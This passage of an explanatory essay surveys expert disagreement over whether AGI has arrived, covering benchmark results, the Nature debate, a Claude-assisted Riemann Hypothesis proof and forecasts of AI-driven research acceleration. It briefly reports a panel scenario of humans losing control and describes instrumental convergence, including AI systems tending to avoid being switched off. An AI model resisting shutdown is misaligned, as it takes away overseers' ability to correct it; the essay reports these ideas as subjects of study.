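The panel's scenario is partly compatible with Narayanan's view. He denies that any single milestone in a lab will transform everything, and the panel described a loss of control without any milestone. "No one ever flips a switch, right?" the speaker asked. But Narayanan thinks people will have decades to adapt, while the panel's scenario gave them about a year.

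At the Curve, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a research centre, proposed a definition of "minimum viable superintelligence". Such an AI could handle every kind of input, work by itself for long periods, and keep learning. It would be far better than people at many tasks, though perhaps still unable to braid a child's hair. Toner expects it in perhaps five to ten years and doesn't think it requires any extraordinary breakthrough. Sutton would presumably disagree, since he thinks current methods can't provide continual learning. If systems clearly learn from experience over the next few years without a new architecture, that would strongly favour Toner's view over his.

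People at the large conferences seem far less preoccupied with AGI than those at the Curve, who worried about whether anyone would still be in control. The Atlantic found "AGI" in hardly any paper titles at NeurIPS 2025. At ICML in July, Narayanan described "great anxiety in the AI community", but it was mostly about whether researchers would still have work to do.

The type of meeting is probably the main reason for the difference. The Curve brings together people who already think about advanced AI for a living, while most of the more than 20,000 people at ICML had come to hear about something else. But ten months passed between NeurIPS 2025 and the Curve, and Pariser thinks the Hugging Face attack during that time was a turning point. One lab leader said it had made him substantially more worried about losing control. A large conference in October might have been gloomier too. Pariser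 warns that he saw only a small part of the Curve and that his own interests shaped what he noticed.

### How conferences choose their speakers

Conference organisers choose speakers to cover a range of subjects. NeurIPS's *2025 Invited Speaker Lineup Announced* (2025) lists six researchers in areas including theory, reinforcement learning, cognitive science, and AI and society. ICML also announced six speakers from different fields for 2026, including Narayanan.

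A committee that wants one talk on AI and society will invite one speaker, whether 5% or 50% of the field agrees with her. The committee's members are not chosen at random either. According to NeurIPS (2026), senior organisers, most of whom had done similar jobs before, helped to pick their own teams, and the conference's board then reviewed the choices for "balance, diversity, and excellence".

Conferences choose which talks to host, and people arguing about AGI then quote only some of them. At NeurIPS 2025, for example, Andrew Saxe lectured on how the pathways inside a neural network compete to explain its data (NeurIPS, 2025). He may well have a view on when AGI will arrive, but he had no reason to share it in a lecture on that subject.

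The themes NeurIPS has announced for its invited talks in December 2026 include reinforcement learning but not AGI. AGI may come up anyway, since Sutton gave the reinforcement learning talk the year before and spoke about superintelligence.

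## Claims that AGI has arrived, checked against tests

Seven months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. Unlike Brockman and Huang in September, they said what they meant by intelligence and whom they were comparing AI with. Their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), is an invited comment, so it reports no new experiments.

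### The argument in *Nature*

The lead author, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, wrote the comment with Mikhail Belkin and David Danks, who both work in data science, and the linguist Leon Bergen. Johnson explains in their university's account of the comment that they judge general intelligence by breadth, meaning ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and by depth, meaning doing well in each of them.

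They compare AI with individual people, not with a perfect mind or with humanity as a whole. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. No individual is perfect or can do everything, so general intelligence can't require either.
3. By the requirements that remain, current language models do as well as individual people.
4. Current language models therefore have general intelligence.

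For the third step, the four use tiers of evidence, each more demanding than the last:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, another San Diego team found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- Expert level: gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
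- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They think the best models have reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because very few people reach it either.

They answer several objections by pointing to people with the same limitation. Language models make things up, but people have false memories and biases too. Models have no body, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They also reject demands for profitability, perfect reliability or instant learning, which they think come from industry.

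Hawking's example shows that someone can use intelligence without moving much, but not that intelligence can develop without a body, because Hawking grew up with a healthy one. Still, the lack of a body was never a very good objection to a claim about thinking.

Learning is a harder case for them. A new employee who is hopeless in her first week is usually competent after three months, whereas a language model has the same abilities on its hundredth day as on its first, apart from any notes it has kept. Sutton regards this as the main failing of today's systems. The four could reply that people with severe amnesia can't form lasting memories either, and we still call them intelligent. That's fair, but such a person would struggle to hold most jobs. An AI could therefore be intelligent by the standard of the *Nature* comment and still fall well short of definitions of AGI based on work.

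### Replies to the comment

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short response in *Nature*, then set out their case at greater length. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse the San Diego group of changing the meaning of AGI. They argue that the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which high scores on known tests don't establish. Companies can train models on the tests themselves or on very similar material. The critics point to medical studies in which models kept answering correctly after researchers removed information the models should have needed, but became unreliable after small changes to the questions.

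They also argue that the same behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when they had never seen the pictures before. Few would conclude that pigeons reason abstractly. The critics' more relevant example is a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often gave the same final ratings, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

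This is better evidence than the pigeons because it identifies a difference in behaviour that matters in practice. Anyone who relies on a model's judgement needs to know when that judgement is uncertain. The finding also weakens the San Diego group's answer about made-up facts, since people may make as many mistakes as a model and still be better at noticing when they might be wrong. But the study appeared in 2025, so it is only weak evidence of how Astra would do.

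The critics are less convincing about definitions. They rely on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That definition concerns only what an agent achieves, so someone who accepts it can object that language models fail in too many environments, but not that they succeed by the wrong process.

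Their economic evidence is weaker still. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is a forecast, and productivity gains could also be low if AI were very capable but companies were slow to adopt it, as Narayanan expects.

*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a separate reply in *Nature*, objects to comparing the outputs of people and language models as if both were black boxes. We don't fully understand how the human mind produces its behaviour, so we can only call that behaviour intelligent. Engineers built language models, and we know that they work by predicting text. Vannacci argues that this mechanism explains what the models do, so there is no need to call them intelligent. He would accept that AGI exists only if a system did something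 its known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

If neuroscientists one day explained every human thought in terms of neurons, people would fail Vannacci's test despite being as clever as before. "Predicting text" also describes only what engineers trained a model to do. It doesn't explain how the model finds a correct proof that isn't in its training data. Bergen, one of the four San Diego authors, says that nobody has a detailed account of how these abilities emerged.

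Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) doubt that individuals are the right comparison. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, they argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. They were answering claims about superintelligence, not the *Nature* comment. If their view were the standard for AGI, no single person would pass, so it is more useful as a warning about what AI can replace than as a test of whether AI is intelligent.

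### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman's statements in September varied in strength. In his Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, he thought AI would cross most people's threshold for AGI around that time, but he didn't commit to Astra being the model that did it. He said it might have been the previous model or might be the next one.

At the press briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". But when asked for his own opinion, he said he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, according to the Israeli news site ynet (*OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*).

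OpenAI didn't claim AGI in its launch materials, so the "AGI era" is the personal judgement of OpenAI's president. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and said that at best it was an irrelevant marketing term, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

Brockman could have used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to be "highly autonomous" as well as better than people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares Astra with that definition and finds progress mainly in autonomy. On the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks,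 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating workflows with many steps.

These scores don't show that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work. Showing that would require tests that cover most of the economy, along with the scores of people who do such work for a living. A company also couldn't leave a workflow entirely to a system that scores 41.4% unless it had a cheap way to catch the failures.

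Huang offered even less to check, because he didn't mention anything that Astra can do. In a post on X, reproduced in the Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, he said how many NVIDIA chips OpenAI had used to train Astra, declared that AGI had arrived, congratulated the company and announced that 400,000 more chips were on the way.

It was his second such declaration of the year. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Shortly before the second, he had said that AGI was effectively a meaningless term, TechRadar notes. Huang's company sells the chips that OpenAI uses, so he profits if customers believe that more chips lead to AGI. This doesn't make him wrong, but his claim rests only on his word, without a definition or any evidence.

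### Two scores on the same test

Astra's most disputed result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI into a simple, game-like environment it has never seen. The AI receives no instructions, so it has to figure out how the environment works, what the goal is and how to reach it. Human testers solve essentially all of these environments.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. It used the same model both times but changed the harness, the software around the model.

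Suppose that in one of these games a red block moves only while the player stands on a blue square, and Astra works this out after a dozen failed attempts. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra loses its private reasoning after each move and may have to work out the rule again from whatever the harness still shows it. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own context-management system to keep the reasoning from one move to the next, so Astra can build on what it has discovered.

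The standard harness treats models from different companies alike, so Astra's 62.7% on it, not its 99.9% with the adapter, is the figure to compare with rivals' standard scores. The adapter result gives a better idea of what Astra can do when its developers set it up well. It is also arguably the fairer one to compare with people's results, because human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

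The difference of 37 points also bears on whether AGI requires a model that learns continuously. When Stratechery's interviewer suggested that it might, Brockman replied that it was a detail whether memories are stored in the model or in a scratchpad. He seems to be largely right on ARC-AGI-3, where keeping the reasoning outside the model was enough for a nearly perfect score. But each game is short, and a scratchpad that can hold what a model needs for one game might not hold what an accountant learns in ten years.

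Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the games' levels, according to the AGI Society. A system that tried every possibility would have used far more.

ARC Prize nevertheless says that its result isn't proof of AGI, because the environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. In a game, the player also eventually learns whether a move worked, whereas a manager who hires the wrong person may not find out for a year and may never learn whether someone else would have done better.

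### Research questions from two NeurIPS submissions

Research is closer to the manager's problem than to the game. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked the original authors to judge the agents' work. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model older than Astra.

The agents couldn't have picked up the answers from published papers, and researchers who had just spent months on the same question were among the people best placed to assess the work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. When the team repeated one of the two cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

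Two cases can't establish how often agents fail. If a fraction p of such attempts would satisfy the original authors, and the attempts are independent, the chance of two rejections is

(1 − p)²

Even if agents succeeded half the time, both attempts would fail in one study out of four. The chance of two rejections would be below 5% only if the true success rate were above about 78%. The study therefore counts against the idea that agents can already do this reliably, but it is consistent with nearly every lower success rate.

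People's research often fails review too. ICML accepted about 27% of its submissions in 2026, so two submissions chosen at random would both have been rejected more than half the time. The comparison is rough, because the researchers in the study were not running a conference and may have preferred their own approach. But it suggests that two rejections aren't enough to rank the agents below an ordinary human team.

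The split between engineering and research is more informative than the count. It matches what most of Field's interviewees expected of AI, and Narayanan sees a similar split in software engineering.

### A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

Four months after that study, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

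Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for large enough values of s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians can extend this function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many less obvious points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all those other points have a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the prime numbers follow their expected distribution about as closely as possible.

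Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Nobody could read it all. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small program called a kernel checks that each step in the code follows from basic logical axioms. Unlike Claude, the kernel works by fixed rules, so it can't accept a mistake just because it looks plausible.

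A checker can still mislead people in a few ways. The code might prove something slightly different from the Riemann Hypothesis, for instance that the hypothesis holds for the first trillion zeros. It might assume an extra axiom that contains the conclusion. Or the kernel might have a bug. Within two days, other people had looked for all of these problems:

| Possible problem | Who checked | Result |
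|---|---|---|
| The code proves a different statement | The Lean and Mathlib communities, with two independent comparison tools | The statement is identical to the definition already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics |
| The proof relies on extra assumptions | Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT | The five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The checker has a bug | The same communities and Sutherland, with several separately written kernels | Every kernel accepted the proof |
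| The files don't work on other computers | Dozens of people who compiled them again, including Sutherland | All 175,187 files compiled without errors |

The details about statements, axioms and files come from the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the kernels have themselves been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean endorsed the communities' statement, which expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and also found no errors. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis for a related family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not all the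 functions mathematicians would like to extend it to.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The listing reflects the institute's rules rather than doubts about the proof. A solution must be published in a suitable journal or similar outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it.

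### What Alpöge contributed

No kernel can check who had which idea, and the only detailed account comes from Alpöge, who says he worked with Claude for about six weeks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he steered the search towards certain approaches, while Claude proposed and developed arguments. Claude did more of the work over time, and Alpöge writes that it "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits he doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof.

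Alpöge works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and was preparing to list its shares when he made the announcement. He has an obvious interest in giving Claude credit, although most mathematicians would have an even stronger interest in taking credit for the Riemann Hypothesis themselves. Outsiders could better judge Claude's contribution if they had the full record of the collaboration, because a mathematician might save the AI months of work with one early sentence about which approach to try and which to drop.

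The proof also relied indirectly on human work. It builds on Mathlib, which mathematicians have been assembling for years. People are now trying to turn the proof's 17 million lines into an explanation that specialists can follow, and Rubinstein has already written a draft.

The proof casts serious doubt on forecasts made only a few years ago. In 2023, conference authors surveyed by AI Impacts gave a 50% chance that AI could solve a problem of this kind by 2050. If Alpöge's help was not essential, AI did it 24 years before that date. If it was essential, the milestone has technically not been reached, but few people who answered "2050" are likely to have expected a mathematician and a language model to finish such a proof in six weeks.

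It also weakens one of the arguments against the *Nature* comment. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors had dismissed AI's earlier successes with open problems, partly because some of those problems were obscure and had attracted little effort. The Riemann Hypothesis is neither obscure nor neglected. They had also argued that AI mostly recombines known techniques very quickly. This may also be true of the new proof, and mathematicians will be able to tell once they understand it. But if recombining known techniques can prove the Riemann Hypothesis, it is a much more powerful ability than the critics suggested.

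Access to automatic checking may help explain why the proof succeeded and the two research projects were rejected. Claude could test each step of its argument with Lean and try again whenever a step failed, while the agents in the NeurIPS study had no program to check whether their results would interest an expert. The models also differed, and four months is a long time in AI, so the contrast is only limited evidence.

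So far, only mathematicians and Lean developers have vouched for the proof. Nobody seems to have polled machine-learning researchers on whether it changes their view of AGI. NeurIPS, which opens on 6 December, will be their first very large meeting since the announcement. They are unlikely to agree on what the proof means for AGI. The startup founder in Field's study was waiting for AI's abilities to become more even, and he may see a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as making them less so.

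### Which thresholds AI has met

On 10 September, the AGI Society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence since Turing's imitation game in 1950. It noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities these tests require. For the imitation game, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

One of the tests would make a claim like Huang's easy to check. Gary Marcus, one of the three critics of the *Nature* comment, and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and said that success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to the list in his response to Huang. People can dispute the choice of tasks, but the list makes the standard explicit.

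The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. In the same week as the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to another great open problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the solution, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Claude belongs to another company. Neither proof therefore shows what Astra can do by itself.

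| Threshold | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing as human in conversation | Judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time | Yes, if an older model's result counts |
| The expert level of the *Nature* comment | Its authors thought models had reached it before Astra, which then scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Yes, for those who accept their standard |
| Human-level play on ARC-AGI-3 | Astra scored 99.9% when it kept its reasoning between moves and 62.7% when it didn't | Yes with the adapter, no without it; ARC Prize calls neither score proof of AGI |
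| OpenAI's charter definition | Astra scored 59.3% on office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows, with no scores from human workers beside them | Not shown |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Machines would have to do every task better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones | No |
| Economic transformation | Astra has been available for about three months | Not so far |

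High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the easiest of these to judge. Its definition lets different machines do different tasks, so the AGI Society's warning doesn't apply and the best systems can be counted together. They still fall short, because no one has shown a machine that wires a house better and more cheaply than an electrician, and the two proofs aren't evidence that one can. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis also wouldn't count as unaided work if Alpöge's guidance mattered.

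OpenAI's charter definition is much harder to assess. Testing Astra against it would require listing the economically valuable kinds of work, weighting them, and comparing Astra with people in each. OpenAI, which made Astra, hasn't published such a comparison. Until someone does, any claim about whether Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work is a guess, although its AutomationBench score makes "no" look like the safer guess.

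The question of economic transformation will take longest to settle. An economist would look for several years of growth well above the earlier trend, then try to show that AI caused it. Today's models might prove good enough to transform the economy once companies reorganise around them, as Narayanan believes. But better models will arrive in the meantime, so it may never be clear whether Astra would have been enough.

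## Why researchers disagree

Greg Brockman thinks OpenAI has reached AGI. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award in 2018 for his work on neural networks, thinks the kind of model OpenAI builds will never reach human-level intelligence. Both know the technology well and can see the same test results. They may define AGI differently, or expect different things from current methods and from AI that helps build AI. Their backgrounds and interests may also affect what they believe. The same differences could explain why researchers at the conferences disagree.

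### Different definitions

Anyone who calls a machine intelligent is partly describing it and partly praising it, much as a doctor does who calls a patient healthy. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that people who define AGI therefore have to decide which abilities are worth having. They don't consider this a mistake, but they want people to state their choices openly. Existing definitions differ on at least three of them:

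- Economic value: OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work, so it gives no weight to looking after a sick parent at home. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar suggest testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.
- Physical ability: Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed that a machine should be able to enter an average American home and make coffee. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their levels of AGI without explaining why.
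- Method: some people want a machine to think as humans do, or to be conscious. Morris and colleagues consider only what it can do.

These choices explain part of the public argument. When Jensen Huang first declared in 2026 that AGI had arrived, he had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, according to R&D World. He also put the odds of 100,000 such agents building NVIDIA at zero. Earlier that year, Brockman had said OpenAI was "70 to 80% there", and described AGI as AI that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. LeCun expects human-level AI to also cope with the physical world. Brockman and LeCun could therefore agree that an AI can do all office work but can't drive a car, and still disagree about whether it has reached human level.

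Researchers disagree even when they are given the same definition. Everyone who forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for AI Impacts in 2023 was given the same one, and their dates varied widely. Some may have skimmed it, since respondents dated HLMI and full automation of labor decades apart.

Before his interview study, Severin Field used a shorter definition in a survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He told 111 experts that AGI meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Forty-two percent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation of the answers was 1.31, compared with 1.41 if equal numbers had chosen each option, so opinion was spread almost evenly even with a one-sentence definition. The statement combines how far away AGI is with whether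 to worry about it, but only 27% agreed with a simpler one, that existing methods can produce AGI.

### Missing abilities

LeCun's main objection is that language models don't understand the physical world. He said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself in all conditions, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report. He accepts that language models do very well at code and mathematics, where the next step is relatively predictable, so the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026 doesn't contradict his view.

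In another interview, reported in Taiwan by 鉅亨網 in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI*, LeCun says language models can't predict the consequences of actions or compare them to make a plan. If someone asks whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many models recommend walking because it is close, even though the car has to get there too. LeCun doesn't think tools, databases or longer chains of reasoning can fix this, because they don't change how a model learns.

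He wants to build "world models" instead, which predict what will happen in simplified terms. Someone who pushes an open bottle of water knows that it may fall over, but can't predict every reflection on the glass and doesn't need to. In March 2026, researchers published a small model of this kind, which succeeded in 96% of its attempts at control tasks and planned up to nearly 50 times faster than existing methods. The results are encouraging for his approach, but these were small laboratory tasks, far simpler than driving a car.

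LeCun also has a numerical argument, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) relayed on 30 November. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are roughly words. At three bytes each, they take up 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes

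By the age of four, a child has seen about as much raw data as the largest models are trained on. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't establish the conclusion. Bytes measure the amount of data, not how much anyone can learn from it, and most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before. Children who are born blind receive none of this data and still learn to reason. Companies now also train models on images and video, so a limit on text alone may not limit those models.

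The calculation also makes the teenage driver less impressive, because "a few hours" leaves out the at least sixteen years of visual training she had before her first lesson. LeCun could reply that this is his point, because those years gave her the model of the world that makes driving easy to learn.

Gary Marcus relies more on the industry's record. In a keynote at the Royal Society in October 2025, posted online the following March, he said he had been hearing for 25 years that a little more data would solve the problem next year. According to R&D World, he thinks models still often fail on things unlike their training data, a weakness he first wrote about in 1998. He also argued that the gains from scaling had begun to shrink, and cited Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as disappointments.

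The usual reply is that new models have repeatedly done what critics said AI could not do. Some dated claims support this reply better than others:

| Date | Claim | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | A yearly review of AI progress: AI trails people in competition mathematics | AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad three months later |
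| February 2025 | A respondent in Field's published survey: current language models lack the reasoning to produce new knowledge | Claude helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis in November 2026 |
| October 2025 | Marcus: the gains from scaling are fading | The best FrontierMath score was 40.7% at the end of 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026 |
| December 2025 | Richard Sutton: today's systems can't keep learning | Astra got round this in short games by keeping its reasoning, but Sutton's point about the models themselves stands |
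| October 2026 | LeCun: machines can't learn to drive in a few hours, as a teenager can | Still true |

The first two claims were about the models of the time and may have been correct then, but claims like these can become false with the next release. LeCun makes a much bolder claim, that no language model will ever have certain abilities, and the failures of current models can't prove it.

Marcus's claim about scaling is harder to judge. Mathematics scores rose a great deal after his keynote, but companies also changed how they trained their models, so size alone may not explain the rise.

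The claims in the table that no longer hold are about mathematics and reasoning, where a computer can often check the answer. The two that still hold are about physical skill and learning from experience, where checking is slower. Progress on the first kind of problem is only weak evidence about progress on the second. Optimists have also been wrong, as Geoffrey Hinton was about radiologists.

LeCun predicts that by early 2027 it will be obvious to everyone that AI needs a new approach, though he doesn't expect anyone to have a complete solution by then. Such agreement now looks unlikely, since OpenAI's president thinks the company has already reached AGI.

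### Whether AI research will speed itself up

Two researchers can agree that an ability is missing and still expect different dates for AGI, because only one of them thinks AI will help find it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, mention that an AI built to raise test scores might discover how to learn from few examples and update itself during use. Those abilities are much of what the critics say is missing.

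Cunningham and his co-authors, most of them economists, asked when AI's help would make progress accelerate by itself, without more staff or computing power. Their main calculation, put in terms of doublings, goes like this:

1. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. For efficiency to keep growing at the same rate, effort therefore has to double each time efficiency doubles.
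2. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.
3. If better AI is to supply all the extra effort, those 4.5 points have to double it. Each point must then add about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have passed the threshold only if it had made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

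The team estimates that the true figure has been at most about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% a point. At 15% a point, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over the same 16 points would be only about 4% a point.

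They conclude that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration but is getting stronger. Each new point of capability probably adds more to research than the last, so an average over 16 points may understate what the newest models contribute.

Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and 18 others published the warning *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* on 28 September (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). They focus on a later stage, when AI does all the research and every gain in efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same computers.

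At that stage, the outcome depends on whether doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort, based on historical data from three subfields. If there were no other obstacles, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

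The economists' paper and the warning disagree less than their titles suggest. Both say that AI has not yet passed the threshold. But the economists assume that doubling effort exactly doubles efficiency, and nobody knows this number well. If doubling effort instead produces 1.9 doublings of efficiency, the warning's highest estimate, the economists' threshold falls from about 15% to 8% a point, and the generous estimate of 9% would already exceed it.

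Several things could also slow the process. Training a large model can take three months or more, however clever its designers are. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and the warning calls the evidence on this "mixed". Some improvements also have a natural limit. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast by using the rest. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin in areas such as software and mathematics than across the whole economy.

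Researchers and forecasters are divided too. In Grace and colleagues' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median conference author gave the argument for such a feedback loop an "even chance" of being broadly correct. In a small METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

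Companies could settle part of this argument by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation depends on how much companies spend on running AI for research, but they found almost no data on this.

### Region, employer and experience

Researchers' backgrounds don't seem to explain most of the disagreement over dates. The largest group difference in the AI Impacts surveys is by region, but even the 11-year gap in 2023 between respondents with a first degree from Asia and everyone else was much smaller than the differences between individuals. Nobody has established what causes the regional gap.

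Seniority explains very little. The 2023 survey found no significant difference by citations or years in the field. A reader who plotted the 2022 answers found almost no relationship between experience and predicted dates, and veterans' dates were slightly later than newcomers'. They would be earlier if, as some people believe, researchers always predicted AGI for a safe time after they retire. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio, often called the three "godfathers" of AI, are about as senior as anyone in the field. Hinton and Bengio helped write the September warning, but LeCun took no part, as HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes.

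There is less evidence about subfields. In 2023, AI Impacts added four venues to its survey, and authors there held views similar to those at NeurIPS and ICML. But each venue covers so many subjects that specialists could still differ widely. Field compared safety researchers with other academics and with people in industry. The table gives their average answers, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

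| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups were tiny, so the large differences between them may be unreliable. All the averages for safety researchers could have come from only seven people, and those for industry from 14. In a group of seven, changing one answer from 5 to 1 would lower the average by more than half a point. Field also found most of the safety researchers through the fellowship that funded his survey, so they may already have had similar views.

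People in industry were no more confident in existing methods than academics were. But in the later interviews, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clearer path to AGI. Both results could be right, because most people in industry don't work at those companies or see their newest models.

Field also tested whether scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. He asked about ideas such as instrumental convergence, the tendency of AI systems with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract says just 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

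Respondents who knew more about the idea were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers. Its effect may be even smaller, because the sample included safety researchers, who know these ideas from their work and probably chose that work because they were worried.

Field's experiment is a better test of whether sceptics mostly lack information. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four texts, including an essay on AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention AGI. Their opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. The sample was small, and a short text is much less than a course in AI safety, but the result gives little support to Field's suggestion that sceptics mostly lack information.

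### Incentives

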